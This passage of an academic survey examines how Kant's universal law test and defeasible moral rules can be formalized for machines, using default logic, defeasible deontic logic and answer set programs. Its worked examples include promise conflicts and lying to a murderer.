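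The first half of this reply succeeds, because a world in which everyone follows the test need not be one in which every request for an exception is refused. The second half is aimed at a stronger claim than Millgram needs. He admits that some exceptions survive being made into rules, and needs only the claim that too few do for people to manage their lives. The full parking lot is an example of an exception that doesn't survive. How many survive is an empirical question, and both philosophers offer only examples.

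Piper (2012), in *Kant's Self-Legislation Procedure Reconsidered*, defends Kant by faulting his recent interpreters. She points out that Kant's sentence requires an agent to be *able* to will the maxim as a law, not to will it as one. She accepts Millgram's objections to attempts to turn the formula into a decision procedure that yields particular duties, but she thinks the two contradiction tests have a weaker role, which his objections don't undermine. A Kantian who accepts this defense keeps the tests but gives up using a machine to derive particular duties from them.

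Millgram acknowledges that the objection about complicated maxims depends on the limits of human minds. A program could keep track of far longer rules than a parking guard can, but the objection still applies to a program that tests maxims for people, because the guards, editors and lenders in the world it models would still have to understand one another's policies.

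## Reasons as defaults and defeasible rules of duty

Generalizations about lenders have exceptions, and duties seem to have them too. If you have promised to meet a friend for lunch, you ought to go, unless you pass somebody drowning on the way. A builder could store both kinds of rule as defaults, but they fail differently. The rule that lenders believe promises gives a false prediction about an unusually suspicious lender. Missing lunch to rescue someone involves no false prediction, and your promise still seems to matter, because you owe your friend an explanation.

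### Horty's theory of reasons

In *The Logic of Reasons*, Nair and Horty (2014) describe a case in which you have arranged to meet Emma for lunch and, on the way, find your friend Max drowning in a canal. You have a reason to meet Emma and a reason to rescue Max, but you cannot do both, and nearly everyone thinks you ought to rescue Max. Nair and Horty ask how the two reasons interact to produce that result.

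Horty, in *Developing Default Logic as a Theory of Reasons*, answers with a version of Reiter's default logic in which some defaults are stronger than others. A default has the form X → Y, meaning that X is a reason for Y. The example needs a set W of facts, two defaults and a ranking:

- **W:** Promise, Drowning, ¬(Meet ∧ Rescue)
- **δ₁:** Promise → Meet
- **δ₂:** Drowning → Rescue
- **δ₁ < δ₂**, meaning that δ₂ is stronger

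A *scenario* is any set of defaults that a reasoner might accept. Relative to a scenario S, a default is

- *triggered* if W and the conclusions of S entail its premise;
- *conflicted* if W and the conclusions of S entail the opposite of its conclusion;
- *defeated* if some stronger triggered default has a conclusion that, given W, rules out its own.

(Horty's lecture slides omit W from the definition of defeat, but it is needed here because rescuing Max rules out lunch only given the fact that you cannot do both.) A default is *binding* if it is triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated. The reasoner should accept a scenario only if it contains exactly the defaults that are binding in it. Horty adds a condition to exclude defaults that support only themselves, such as A → A.

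The facts trigger both defaults, and δ₂ defeats δ₁ in every scenario, so {δ₁} fails. The empty scenario fails because it leaves out δ₂, which is binding, and {δ₁, δ₂} fails because its conclusions contradict W, which makes both defaults conflicted. Only {δ₂} is left, so you ought to rescue Max. Horty counts the premise of any triggered default as a reason, so your promise remains a reason to meet Emma even though δ₁ is defeated. This helps explain why you should call her afterwards.

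Sometimes neither default is stronger. Nair and Horty imagine that you have promised a private dinner tonight to each of two identical twins. The resulting default theory has two extensions, one for each dinner. In a 2012 book, Horty develops two deontic logics to capture two intuitions about moral conflicts. Under one, you ought to do whatever appears in *some* extension, so you ought to dine with each twin, though you cannot dine with both. Under the second, you ought to do only what appears in *every* extension, so you ought to dine with one twin or the other.

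### Undercutting

A reason can also fail even when no stronger reason outweighs it. Bagnoli (2015), in *Normative Defeaters*, considers someone who has promised to return a borrowed book. If the owner then decides to give her the book, she is no longer obligated to return it, and doing so would be odd because she would be rejecting a present. The gift is an undercutting defeater, which means that it stops the promise from being a reason to return the book.

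Horty represents undercutting with a predicate, Out. If δ is the default about returning the book, the machine also has the default Gift → Out(δ), and it treats δ as triggered only if the scenario does not imply Out(δ). An undercutter can be undercut too. For example, if an object looks red, you normally conclude that it is red, but not if you have taken a drug that makes everything look red. If you have also taken the antidote, the object's looking red is again a reason to conclude that it is red.

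Horty gives a counterexample to the view that undercutting is an extreme case of weakening, in which a reason loses all its weight. He once developed a theory of this kind, in which an excluded default falls below some threshold of strength. In the counterexample, a captain orders soldiers to do something, a major orders them not to, and a colonel orders them to ignore the major. The soldiers should obviously obey the captain. But if the colonel had pushed the major's order below a threshold, the captain's order, which is weaker still, would be below it too.

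Some promises undercut other reasons. In a case that Horty takes from the philosopher Joseph Raz, Colin has promised to consider only his son's interests when choosing a school. He believes that sending his son to a private school would undermine public education. This would ordinarily be a reason against choosing one, but his promise excludes it. A promise to have lunch with Emma may similarly exclude a better invitation as a reason to cancel, but it would hardly exclude the need to save a drowning friend.

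### Priorities and uncertain facts

Someone has to specify for the machine that δ₂ is stronger than δ₁. Nair and Horty mention several sources of priority, such as authority (a colonel outranks a major) and reliability (a meteorologist knows more about tomorrow's rain than a passer-by). But people also argue about which reasons matter more. Horty therefore lets defaults have conclusions like "δ₁ < δ₂", perhaps because a life is at stake. The machine then checks each scenario using the ranking that scenario implies.

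A ranking of reasons does not specify how the machine should combine them. Nair and Horty describe a man who would rather skip a distant relative's wedding. The inconvenience of going outweighs the pleasure of seeing either his aunt Olive or his aunt Petunia, but not the pleasure of seeing both. A builder can add a fourth reason, the presence of both aunts, and rank it above the inconvenience, but Nair and Horty know of no successful general account of how the strength of such a combined reason depends on its parts.

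Uncertain facts cause more trouble. Suppose the machine only presumes that you cannot do both, because the restaurant is far from the canal. The builder moves this statement out of W and into a third default, δ₀: Far → ¬(Meet ∧ Rescue). Horty's definitions now allow three scenarios:

- With {δ₀, δ₂}, you rescue Max and miss lunch.
- With {δ₁, δ₂}, you do both, and the machine infers that this must be possible after all.
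- With {δ₀, δ₁}, you have lunch while Max drowns.

Ranking δ₂ above δ₁ no longer helps, because a rescue rules out lunch only together with δ₀. Making δ₀ the strongest default does not help either, because its conclusion alone rules out neither act.

Nair and Horty warn against reasoning like that in the scenario {δ₁, δ₂}, where a person decides that she ought to do both things and infers that she can. They recommend settling which acts are compatible before weighing the reasons for them. A machine could first use defaults to draw conclusions about the facts, then hold those conclusions fixed while it works out what the person ought to do. The default theory of promising needed the same precaution.

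### Defeasible deontic logic

Lawyers deal with rules that have exceptions all the time, and a second family of logics grew up largely around legal reasoning. The logician Donald Nute introduced defeasible logic in the 1980s, and Guido Governatori and others have developed versions that include obligations and permissions. A theory in defeasible deontic logic contains facts and up to three kinds of rule:

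- A *strict rule* has no exceptions.
- A *defeasible rule*, written with the arrow ⇒, supports its conclusion unless a conflicting rule prevents this.
- A *defeater* can block a conclusion but cannot establish one. A message that Emma may have a fever could block the conclusion that you ought to meet her, without showing that you ought not to.

A *superiority relation*, written >, records which rules override which others.

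Governatori, Rotolo and Riveret, in *A Deontic Argumentation Framework based on Deontic Defeasible Logic*, explain that logicians traditionally define such logics by the conditions for a proof, although they also give a version based on arguments. In outline, the machine may conclude defeasibly that an act is obligatory if three conditions hold:

1. Some strict or defeasible rule makes the act obligatory, and the machine has proved everything that the rule requires.
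2. The facts and strict rules alone do not establish the opposite.
3. Every rule against the act, including any defeater or explicit permission to omit it, either has a requirement that the machine has shown to be unprovable or is weaker than some applicable rule in favor of the act.

For the lunch, the builder could write these rules, where ⇒ₒ means that the conclusion is an obligation:

- **r₁:** promise ⇒ₒ meet
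- **r₂:** drowning ⇒ₒ rescue
- **r₃:** obligatory(rescue), far ⇒ₒ ¬meet
- **r₃ > r₁**

No rule opposes r₂, so you ought to rescue Max. This conclusion and the distance make r₃ applicable. Rule r₃ conflicts with r₁ and is stronger, so you ought *not* to meet Emma, and the machine cannot prove that you ought to meet her.

The verdict is the same as Horty's, but uncertainty about the distance now causes fewer problems. The machine has to prove "far" before it can use r₃, and it cannot use an obligation as evidence that you will do the act. If "far" rests on a defeasible rule about traffic, the two duties provide no argument against it. Defeaters, however, are less precise than Out. Suppose Emma releases you from your promise, but you still have to bring her the only key to her apartment. Out(δ₁) removes only the reason that the promise gave. A defeater against "meet" also blocks the duty to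 meet her that comes from the key, unless the builder ranks the rule about the key above the defeater.

A logic of duties can yield absurd conclusions when two duties conflict and neither outranks the other. Nair and Horty suppose that you have promised Sam to meet him for a drink and promised Melissa not to. If you ought to keep both promises, two plausible principles cause trouble: you ought to do whatever follows from what you ought to do, and two consistent oughts combine into one. Since you ought to meet Sam, you ought to meet him or throw him into a canal. This is consistent with your duty not to meet him, so the two combine, and you ought to meet him or throw him into a canal, and also not meet him. It follows that you ought to throw him into a canal. Defeasible deontic logic avoids this because the machine can prove neither obligation when the promises are unranked.

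But is it then *permissible* to meet Sam? *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012) discusses explicit permissions that work as exceptions to obligations. Such permissions are strong, whereas an act is weakly permissible if the machine merely fails to prove a prohibition. Olson's permissions are weak. Governatori (2025) still lists weak permission among the particular challenges for logics of argument about duties. When promises conflict, a builder can treat the failure to prove either obligation as permission to do as you like, or can stop the machine from drawing any conclusion until the conflict is resolved. The second option seems better for a Kantian machine when the conflict is about facts, because otherwise conflicting rules about lenders will again permit the false promise.

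*Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026) also uses this logic to encode laws for robots, with facts, strict and defeasible rules, and a ranking of the rules. Operators for belief, intention and obligation define different types of agents. This approach suits duties that somebody has already written down, whereas Kant's test is meant to derive duties.

### Does dyadic deontic logic answer Powers?

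Singh claims to have met Powers's demand for a nonmonotonic logic by using dyadic deontic logic, in which O{A|B} means that A is obligatory in context B. The lunch example is a good test of this claim.

Singh uses a version by José Carmo and Andrew Jones, who designed it for duties that arise when someone has broken another duty, and it handles such cases well. You ought to meet Emma given your promise, O{meet | promise}, and you ought to apologize if you fail to, O{apologize | promise ∧ ¬meet}. In a context where you do not meet her, the obligation to meet her lapses and the obligation to apologize applies.

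Max's case is harder because, in Carmo and Jones's logic, an obligation carries over to any narrower context in which you can still fulfill it. You could meet Emma and let Max drown, so O{meet | promise} implies O{meet | promise ∧ drowning}. The obligations to meet Emma and to rescue Max then hold in the same context. To avoid this, the builder would have to write O{meet | promise ∧ ¬drowning} and then exclude fires, heart attacks and every other emergency. Nonmonotonic logics were developed largely to make such lists unnecessary.

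Some dyadic logics lack this rule, and in them O{meet | promise} is compatible with O{¬meet | promise ∧ drowning}. The machine must still determine which context applies. If its only information is that you made a promise, it can conclude that you should go to lunch only by assuming that nothing else relevant has happened, and it must drop this assumption when somebody shouts from the canal. The dyadic formula does not cover making the assumption or dropping it. *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)* (2026) concerns obligations that are both conditional and defeasible, which are separate features.

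Singh checked whether obligations can contradict each other. Carmo and Jones's logic allows this by itself, but not once Singh adds Kant's formula as an axiom. Ruling out contradictory duties is in the spirit of Kant, but it does not determine whether the machine should give up the lunch or the rescue.

The claim is weaker still for background facts, which are not obligations. Singh's convention of trust, for example, remains a strict rule however the logic treats obligations. Singh's system therefore does not meet Powers's demand. A builder could, however, keep its dyadic obligations and add a defeasible logic for the facts.

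### Conflicting grounds of obligation

Kant would reject any logic in which duties conflict. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he argues that a duty makes an action necessary, and that two opposed rules cannot be necessary at the same time. He says that *grounds* of obligation can conflict, but that the stronger ground then prevails and the other does not amount to a duty.

Kant's distinction between grounds of obligation and duties fits both logics well. A ground resembles a triggered default, or a rule whose requirements the machine has proved, while a duty resembles what the machine finally concludes. Your promise to Emma is a ground, and rescuing Max is your duty. Horty's cautious logic, on which you should dine with one twin or the other, is compatible with Kant's view, but the logic on which you should dine with each of them is not. *Formalizing Kant's Rules*, by Evans, Sergot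 and Stephenson, is a precedent for expressing Kant's rules in roughly this way. It interprets the rules in his theory of knowledge as procedures that, much like defaults, are neither true nor false, though it leaves moral rules to future work.

Kant does not explain in that passage what makes one ground stronger than another. The seemingly natural ranking of perfect duties, such as keeping promises, above imperfect ones, such as helping others, would implausibly require you to keep a promise to meet for lunch instead of helping someone in need.

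The universal law test can do better if the machine applies it to the maxims that are in conflict. One maxim is to miss a lunch appointment in order to save somebody from drowning. If everyone acted on it, people could still save lives this way and friends would still make lunch plans, so the maxim passes. The other is to leave somebody to drown in order to be on time for lunch. People could be punctual in a world where everyone did this, but you could not will such a world, since you might need rescuing yourself. This maxim fails by the same argument Kant gives against never helping anyone. The test therefore gives the builder a reason for r₃ > r₁, which would otherwise have to come from moral intuition. But the maxims must mention both the appointment and the drowning, so the machine still needs to know that these are the relevant facts.

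### Bagnoli's objection

On this proposal, a machine would store "keep your promises" as a default and revise it when a conflict arises, much as an agent revises one of Korsgaard's provisionally universal maxims. Bagnoli objects that this confuses reasoning from default norms with reasoning from universal principles.

In Bagnoli's example, Martha thinks she should return borrowed books to their owners, and she has never met an exception. There may be none, or she may have been lucky or too inattentive to notice one. Bagnoli says that in a system of default norms, asking which of these is true would be irrelevant or even unintelligible. For a Kantian it is the main question, because the universal law test is supposed to rule out maxims that merely happen to work. Bagnoli also thinks that relying on defaults encourages people to accept norms from habit or tradition, whereas Kant wants them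 to reason for themselves.

Legitimate and arbitrary exceptions can also have the same form in a default theory. A librarian excuses Barbara from a fine because one of her parents is a generous donor. An usher lets Andrej into a theater without a ticket because he once served it devotedly as director. Most people would object to Barbara's exception and might accept Andrej's, but a builder could write both as defaults that disable the usual rule.

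The best reply starts from Bagnoli's own distinction. She argues that the requirement of universality cannot have defeaters, because it is part of what reasoning is, but that "any substantive moral reason is in principle defeasible". A machine could likewise treat the test as strict and the duties it produces as defaults. For each default, it would store the maxim it tested and the facts it used. It could then answer Martha's question by showing why returning books is more than a habit that has worked so far. If the owner gave her the book as a present, the machine would test a new maxim rather than simply add an exception. Barrish (2018), in *The Shape of Ethics*, suggests a similar division, in which Kant's theory explains why something is a good reason and ordinary principles, which have exceptions, serve as a guide. Barrish admits that this is not strictly Kant's own position.

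The reply works better for Martha than for Barbara. Barbara's maxim might be to leave fines unpaid when a parent is a donor, in order to save money. If every donor's child did this, the library would survive and the children would save money, so the maxim passes on the practical reading. The machine could reject it only by determining that Barbara would use any excuse to avoid paying, and testing that policy instead.

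Bagnoli has a deeper objection. She denies that practical reasoning consists in applying a procedure, and she holds that much of it lies in describing one's circumstances, a description that a machine of this kind receives as input. If she is right, the machine does not reason as a Kantian agent does, however carefully it records its derivations. This matters a good deal to anyone who wants a machine to be a moral agent, but less to someone who wants to check a maxim, because she can describe the circumstances herself and look up which facts the verdict depends on.

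## Answer set programs and event calculus for Kantian and rival rules

Since 2007, several researchers have written moral rules with exceptions as programs that a solver can run. Most of their test cases involve lying, often to someone who would use the truth to kill. The programs make it easy to find the rule behind a verdict. But only the earliest program discussed here turns a maxim into a law for everyone, as Kant's test requires, so a program labeled "Kantian" can easily leave the test out.

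### Computing an answer set by hand

A rule in an answer set program looks like this:

```
a :- b, not c.
```

It means we may conclude a if b holds and nothing in the program establishes c. A rule with nothing on the right is a fact. A rule with nothing on the left is a constraint, which rejects any set of conclusions in which everything on its right holds. `-c` means that c is false, while `not c` is negation as failure, which means only that nothing in the program establishes c.

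Suppose a borrower has promised to repay, and the bank either believes or suspects him:

```
promises.
believed  :- promises, not suspected.
suspected :- promises, not believed.
```

To find the answer sets, we guess a set S and check it in three steps:

1. Delete every rule that contains "not x" for some x in S.
2. Delete the "not" conditions from the remaining rules.
3. Derive everything that follows from what is left, which logicians call the reduct. If the result is exactly S, then S is an answer set.

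Every answer set must contain the fact `promises`, so there are four candidates:

| Candidate S: `promises` plus ... | Rules left besides the fact | What follows, besides `promises` | Answer set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | both | `believed`, `suspected` | no |
| `believed` | only the rule for `believed` | `believed` | yes |
| `suspected` | only the rule for `suspected` | `suspected` | yes |
| both | neither | nothing | no |

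The two answer sets correspond to the two extensions that Reiter's logic gives for a borrower who has promised to repay but has been bankrupt. The method is close to Reiter's, but these programs mention only finitely many people and acts, so a solver can check every case and will always finish. Dyoub and colleagues note that a program with no constraints and no loops through "not" is equivalent to one in Prolog, an older logic programming language. The program here does have such a loop, between `believed` and `suspected`, and it produces the two answer sets.

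### Ganascia's three encodings of a lie

In 1797, Kant replied to Benjamin Constant, who had argued that nobody has a right to a truth that harms others. Both used the example of the murderer at the door. *Ethical System Formalization using Non-Monotonic Logics* (Ganascia, 2007) encodes this example under three moral theories. In each program, the agent must give exactly one answer, and telling the truth leads to a murder.

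The first program follows what Ganascia calls Aristotelian rules. The agent may do anything that is not unjust, and an act can be unjust if its worst consequence is worse than the worst consequence of an alternative. Under two default rules, a lie is worse than any other act unless the program lists it as better, and so is a murder. Since the program lists neither as better than the other, each is worse than the other. The rules for "just" and "unjust" then form a loop like the one between `believed` and `suspected`, and the agent tells the truth in half of the answer sets and lies in the other half. If the program also includes the fact that a lie is better than a murder, the agent lies in every answer set. Ganascia points out that nothing in the system justifies this fact.

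The Kantian program drops these comparisons. In shortened form, with S standing for either truth or lie, its main rules are:

```
maxim(P, S) :- person(P), maxim(me, S).
untrust(P)  :- maxim(P, lie).
trust(P)    :- person(P), not untrust(P).
ideal_world :- trust(P).
:- not ideal_world.
```

The first rule gives everyone the agent's maxim. The next two make a person trustworthy unless lying is that person's maxim, and the last two require at least one trustworthy person. If the agent's maxim is to lie, everyone has that maxim, nobody is trustworthy and the constraint rejects the answer set. If the maxim is to tell the truth, everyone is trustworthy and the constraint allows the answer set. The agent therefore has to tell the murderer the truth.

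The fourth rule above corrects the published one, which reads "ideal world ← not trust(P)". Under the published rule, a world is ideal if somebody is not trustworthy, so the program would reject the truth and keep the lie, reversing Kant's verdict. The paper's explanation and reported result both fit the corrected rule, so the extra "not" is probably a misprint.

This program universalizes a maxim, but the maxim contains no purpose, so the program cannot find a practical contradiction. It rejects lying because Ganascia requires an ideal world to contain trust, whether or not the agent's plan needs any. Wright (2018), in *Rightful Machines*, objects that this turns Kant's imperative into a judgment about consequences, and that the answer sets merely reflect choices Ganascia made in writing the program. The objection seems right about the trust constraint, but less so about the rule that gives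 everyone the same maxim. Wright also observes that, in the program, a maxim of murder causes no loss of trust, so the constraint does not rule it out.

Replacing the constraint with the agent's purpose of being believed would not be enough. In this program, a person loses trust only through her own maxim. This is an advantage over Olson's rule, under which a single liar ends all trust. When Ganascia adds a man named Peter who lies to prevent murders, only Peter becomes untrustworthy. But it also means that the agent's lie would fail even if nobody else lied. For universalizing to make a difference, trust has to depend on how common lying is.

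In the version of the program that Wright quotes, other people receive the agent's maxim unless they already have a different one, so the universal law is itself a default. Combined with the requirement of one trustworthy person, this rule lets the agent's lie pass if there is a single known truth-teller. Allowing exceptions to the universal law defeats the point of the test, though they may belong in the facts about lenders.

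Ganascia's third program encodes Constant's reply as a rule that one should tell the truth unless the person asking does not deserve it. A person does not deserve it if the worst consequence of telling the truth is worse than a lie. All the answer sets now contain the lie, although no fact ranks lying above murder. This is because the default values make murder worse than lying and lying worse than murder, but the exception checks only whether murder is worse.

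The idea that some people do not deserve the truth comes from Constant, but Ganascia defined who those people are. Wright adds that Constant's principle might permit a lie without requiring it, in which case some answer sets should still include telling the truth.

### The event calculus and what persists

None of these programs represents time. The event calculus does, by stating which events start and end which conditions. Logicians call such conditions fluents. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017), in *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*, use a version in which a fluent holds at time T if an event started it at T−1, or if this rule applies:

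```
holds(F, T) :- holds(F, T-1), not clipped(F, T-1).
```

"Clipped" means that an event ended the fluent. The rule expresses inertia, meaning that a fluent that held a moment ago still holds unless an event ended it. Because of the "not", a builder avoids the technical version of the frame problem, which is having to list everything that each event leaves unchanged. Berreby and colleagues exempt some fluents from inertia, so that they last for only one time point. They also add automatic events, which happen as soon as their preconditions hold, without anyone deciding to cause them.

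The bank's reaction to false promises could be an automatic event. Suppose at time 0 the bank trusts borrowers, the courts are open, and everyone who needs money makes a false promise. This makes false promising general, at which point the bank finds out and stops trusting borrowers.

| Time | Is false promising general? | Does the bank trust borrowers? | Are the courts open? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | yes | yes |
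| 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | no | yes |

The bank finds out only at time 1, and its loss of trust takes effect one step later, so it still trusts borrowers at time 1. The courts stay open by inertia. Karli gets a loan if she asks at time 1 but not if she asks at time 2. Unlike Olson's logic, the program can also represent that Karli has no money at time 0 and has some later.

### Four models and a medical dilemma

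Berreby and colleagues complain that many earlier programs contain the moral answer in advance. For example, Pereira and co-authors wrote a rule against intentional killing, but the programmer had to state which acts end in an intentional killing. Berreby and colleagues want to shift the burden of moral reasoning "from the programmer to the program itself". They divide the work among four models:

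- The *action model* uses the event calculus to simulate each available act separately.
- The *causal model* traces chains of consequences. A fluent is a consequence of the event that starts it, and an event is a consequence of the fluents that are its preconditions.
- The *model of the good* gives each event a weight, based on how many people it affects, who they are, and which values or rights are at stake.
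- The *model of the right* contains eight moral theories, each of which permits or forbids acts.

The first two models contain no ethics, so a builder can change the moral theory and leave the rest alone.

In the test case, a doctor chooses among three experimental treatments and simulates giving each to 100 patients. The treatment called Gamma cures the most patients, 50, but 30 of them survive only because they receive organs from the 30 patients it kills. In the first version, the good is helpfulness, so each cure counts as 1, each death as −1, and each unchanged patient as 0.

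| | Alpha | Beta | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cured / killed / unchanged | 15 / 20 / 65 | 30 / 25 / 45 | 50 / 30 / 20 |
| Act utilitarianism (choose the best total) | forbidden | forbidden | permitted |
| Rule utilitarianism | permitted | permitted | permitted |
| Ban on killing | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| Kantian module | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| Doctrine of double effect | forbidden | permitted | forbidden |

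The Kantian module encodes the formula that forbids treating people merely as means, not the universal law test. It forbids any act that causes an event that involves people and is not the act's aim. The doctor aims to cure, and the deaths are not part of that aim, so the module forbids all three treatments.

This rule is a poor translation of Kant's formula. An unchanged patient is also "involved" without being part of the aim, so the module would forbid a harmless treatment that left even one patient unchanged. It would permit an assassination that affected only the target, because the target's death is the aim. It also fails to distinguish Gamma, where the doctor uses the dead as a source of organs, from Beta, where the deaths help nobody. The double effect module does distinguish them, because it forbids producing a good effect by means of a bad one, and here it comes closer to Kant's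 formula than the Kantian module does. Berreby and colleagues acknowledge that theirs is only one of many possible translations.

Universalization appears only in the module for rule utilitarianism, which judges an act by what would happen if people generally adopted the rule behind it. The doctor classifies all three treatments under the rule "uncertain cures", and the program adds their totals (−5 for Alpha, 5 for Beta and 20 for Gamma) without ever simulating general adoption. Since the sum is positive, the program permits all three, including Alpha, which kills more patients than it cures. If the doctor had put Alpha under its own rule, the module would have forbidden it.

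In a second version, the good is respect for the right to life, and any event that involves people without violating this right counts toward the good. Unchanged patients now count as 1 each. Alpha scores 60, Beta 50 and Gamma 40, so act utilitarianism permits only Alpha. The Kantian verdicts stay the same because that module does not use the model of the good. The programmer evidently still has to supply the aims, the weights and the classification of acts under rules.

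The framework could nevertheless run Kant's test, because it already compares simulations. In one simulation, called `actual`, only Karli would make a false promise. In the other, called `law`, so would everyone covered by Olson's universal law. The test would then need one more rule, where A is an act and G its purpose:

```
forbidden(A) :- aim(A, G), achieved(actual, G), not achieved(law, G).
```

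The rule forbids an act if it achieves its purpose now but would not if everyone acted the same way. With the bank modeled as above, it forbids Karli's false promise as long as the builder checks a loan request made at time 2 or later. If the builder forgets to include the bank's reaction, inertia favors permission, because trust persists, Karli gets her money in both simulations and the maxim passes.

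### Wright on conflicts of legal duty

Wright thinks machine ethics has concentrated on the wrong duties. Kant distinguishes duties of right, which a state may enforce, from duties of virtue, which nobody can enforce because they concern a person's reasons for acting. Someone who honors a contract only for fear of a lawsuit has fully met her legal duty. Wright argues that machines should follow duties of right, so a maxim's purpose is irrelevant and the universal law test has nothing to apply to. He keeps only Kant's demand that public laws form a consistent system to which everyone could consent.

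Laws do conflict, however. Wright, in *A Deontic Logic for Programming Rightful Machines*, takes up an example in which one statute requires punishing killers, another forbids punishing minors, and a minor has killed someone. With the names spelled out, Wright's program is:

```
killed. minor. act.
punish  :- killed, not q1.
q1      :- act, not punish.
-punish :- minor, not q2.
q2      :- act, not -punish.
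```

Here `q1` means that the first statute has an exception in this case, and `q2` means that the second does. The program has three answer sets. In one, the court punishes the minor and the second statute has an exception. In another, the court does not punish her and the first statute has an exception. In the third, both statutes have exceptions and nothing follows about punishment. Wright adds a constraint that requires a ruling, which removes the third answer set.

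The two remaining answer sets share only the facts of the case, so a skeptical reasoner would conclude nothing about punishment. Wright argues that this is unacceptable under Kantian justice, because the state will either punish the minor or not, and if the law leaves her rights undetermined, either choice is wrongful coercion. Kant also holds that no private person has authority to settle such a dispute. The logic must therefore be credulous and accept exactly one answer set, whose conclusions then guide later inferences, such as whether to imprison her. Wright uses the solver only to list the options. A court or legislature chooses one, and the programmer then writes the corresponding exception into the statute.

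For the same reason, Wright rejects an automatic preference for the more specific rule. Suppose killers should be punished and soldiers should not, and all the soldiers in question are killers. The rule about soldiers is more specific, but a particular soldier's killings may be war crimes. Wright wants public authorities to decide which rule takes priority, because the decision is a legal one.

This is a good argument that somebody has to decide, but it gives the machine no reason to pick an answer set by itself. It also does not apply to background facts. A court can exempt minors from punishment, but its ruling cannot change whether a bank believed Karli. If the universal law test yields one answer set in which the bank believes her and one in which it does not, the machine needs more information about banks.

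Wright also encodes Kant's 1797 essay, and reads it differently from Ganascia. On this reading, Kant defends a legal duty of truthfulness in official declarations, such as testimony in court, and does not address whether it would be unethical to lie to a murderer at home. The program has three rules with possible exceptions:

- A witness must tell the truth in testimony.
- A person may lie out of philanthropy, that is, to prevent harm.
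- A person must lie out of philanthropy.

In the test case, a witness lies under oath to protect someone. Three possible exceptions make eight combinations. Three of these are inconsistent, one is empty and one gives no ruling, which leaves three answer sets. In these, the witness must tell the truth, must lie, or may lie. Wright then supposes that a court makes perjury a strict exception to both rules about philanthropy. As a result, only the duty to tell the truth remains. Wright thinks Kant would have reached this result more directly, by writing the first rule without any possible exception.

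The program gives a different result for the murderer at the door. Its definition of testimony requires an oath, and a person answering her own front door has not sworn one, so the duty of truthfulness does not apply. Both remaining answer sets allow her to lie. If Wright's reading is correct, programs that represent Kant's view as a ban on all lies encode a position that Kant does not defend in this essay.

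### Icard and colleagues on two lies

Ganascia's group in Paris has continued this work. In 2021, Bourgne, Sarmiento and Ganascia published a framework that handles simultaneous acts and omissions. Omissions, such as refusing to help, matter for Kant's test. *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (2022) implements actual causality, which concerns what caused a particular event, in answer set programming.

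*Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (Icard, Bourgne and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest program, which again deals with lying. Its example is a stylized version of Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, set in the Spanish Civil War. Falangist soldiers demand that their prisoner Pablo reveal where his comrade Ramon is hiding. Pablo believes that Ramon is at his family's house. He first says that Ramon is in Madrid, which is false. When pressed again, he intends another lie and names the cemetery, but Ramon happens to be there and the soldiers kill him.

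The program stores Pablo's beliefs separately from the facts and applies the same causal rules to both, so it can compare what he expects with what happens. A statement is dishonest if Pablo does not believe it, even if it turns out to be true. The program then evaluates his choices under several theories:

| Theory | "Madrid" | "The cemetery" |
|---|---|---|
| Kant: never be dishonest | forbidden | forbidden |
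| Constant, first version: lie to those who do not deserve the truth | permitted | permitted |
| Constant, second version: lie if honesty would be worse | permitted | permitted |
| Best expected consequences | permitted, with a plan to escape | forbidden |
| Best actual consequences | permitted | forbidden |

Separating the two versions of Constant improves on Ganascia's program, which defined not deserving the truth by its consequences. If the questioner is a friend who has a private motive to kill Ramon but is not a murderer by nature, the first version forbids the lie and the second still permits it. To test this variant, Icard and colleagues only had to delete the fact that labels the questioner a murderer. They wrote both exceptions themselves, as interpretations of Constant.

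Their Kantian theory is much simpler. One rule states that any dishonest statement violates a maxim, and another forbids enabling a killing. No rule has anyone else adopt Pablo's maxim, so the program encodes prohibitions that Kant supposedly endorsed but doesn't test whether they follow from his formula. At least if Pablo judges by his own beliefs, the two prohibitions together rule out every location he could name, because he expects the honest answer to get Ramon killed. Silence would violate neither prohibition under the published rules, though the soldiers would harm Pablo for it.

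An earlier version of the program, in *Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (Icard, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2025), gave some different verdicts. There, the second version of Constant forbids naming the cemetery, and the theory of actual consequences forbids both lies because it adds up their effects. The Kantian verdict is the same in both versions of the program. But a rule against all dishonesty ignores every other feature of the situation, so this stability is not evidence that the rule captures Kant well.

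The program currently treats whether the soldiers find a statement credible as a fixed fact, and a builder would have to change this to run the universal law test on Pablo's lie. If every prisoner lied about where his comrades were, soldiers would come to expect it, so credibility should depend on how many prisoners lie. Korsgaard's defense of lying to the murderer at the door would not help Pablo, because it relies on the murderer hiding who he is, and the soldiers are not hiding anything.

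The verdict would then depend on Pablo's purpose. If he lies to escape while the soldiers search Madrid, his plan fails once they expect lies, and the practical reading forbids the lie. If he only wants to keep Ramon safe, an answer the soldiers don't believe still won't lead them to Ramon. But silence would protect Ramon just as well, so the lie would no longer be what keeps him safe.

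## Where the background facts come from

In the systems described so far, programmers supplied the facts, such as whether soldiers believe a prisoner or when lenders stop trusting borrowers. This works for a few test cases, but a machine that tests maxims of every kind would need facts about every kind of practice. Programmers can instead learn rules from labeled cases, estimate the facts from surveys and records, or ask a language model.

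| Source | Coverage | Typical error | Whose bias gets in | Can a person inspect it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | Only what the builder thinks of | Missing exceptions | The builder's | Yes, line by line |
| Rules learned from cases | Situations like the cases | Rules that are too broad or too narrow | That of whoever labels the cases | Yes, both rules and cases |
| Surveys and records | Whatever somebody has asked or recorded | Wrong predictions about unfamiliar situations | That of the people in the data | The data, but not always the estimate |
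| Language models | Almost any topic | Plausible statements that are false | That of the people who wrote the training text | The answers, but not easily their origin |

### Facts written by hand

Singh needs only a few facts, most of them fairly uncontroversial, but grants that every application requires some background facts of its own. The main advantage of handwritten facts is that anyone can read them and object. A reader of Olson's premise that people believe promises only if nobody makes false ones can see at once that it is too strong.

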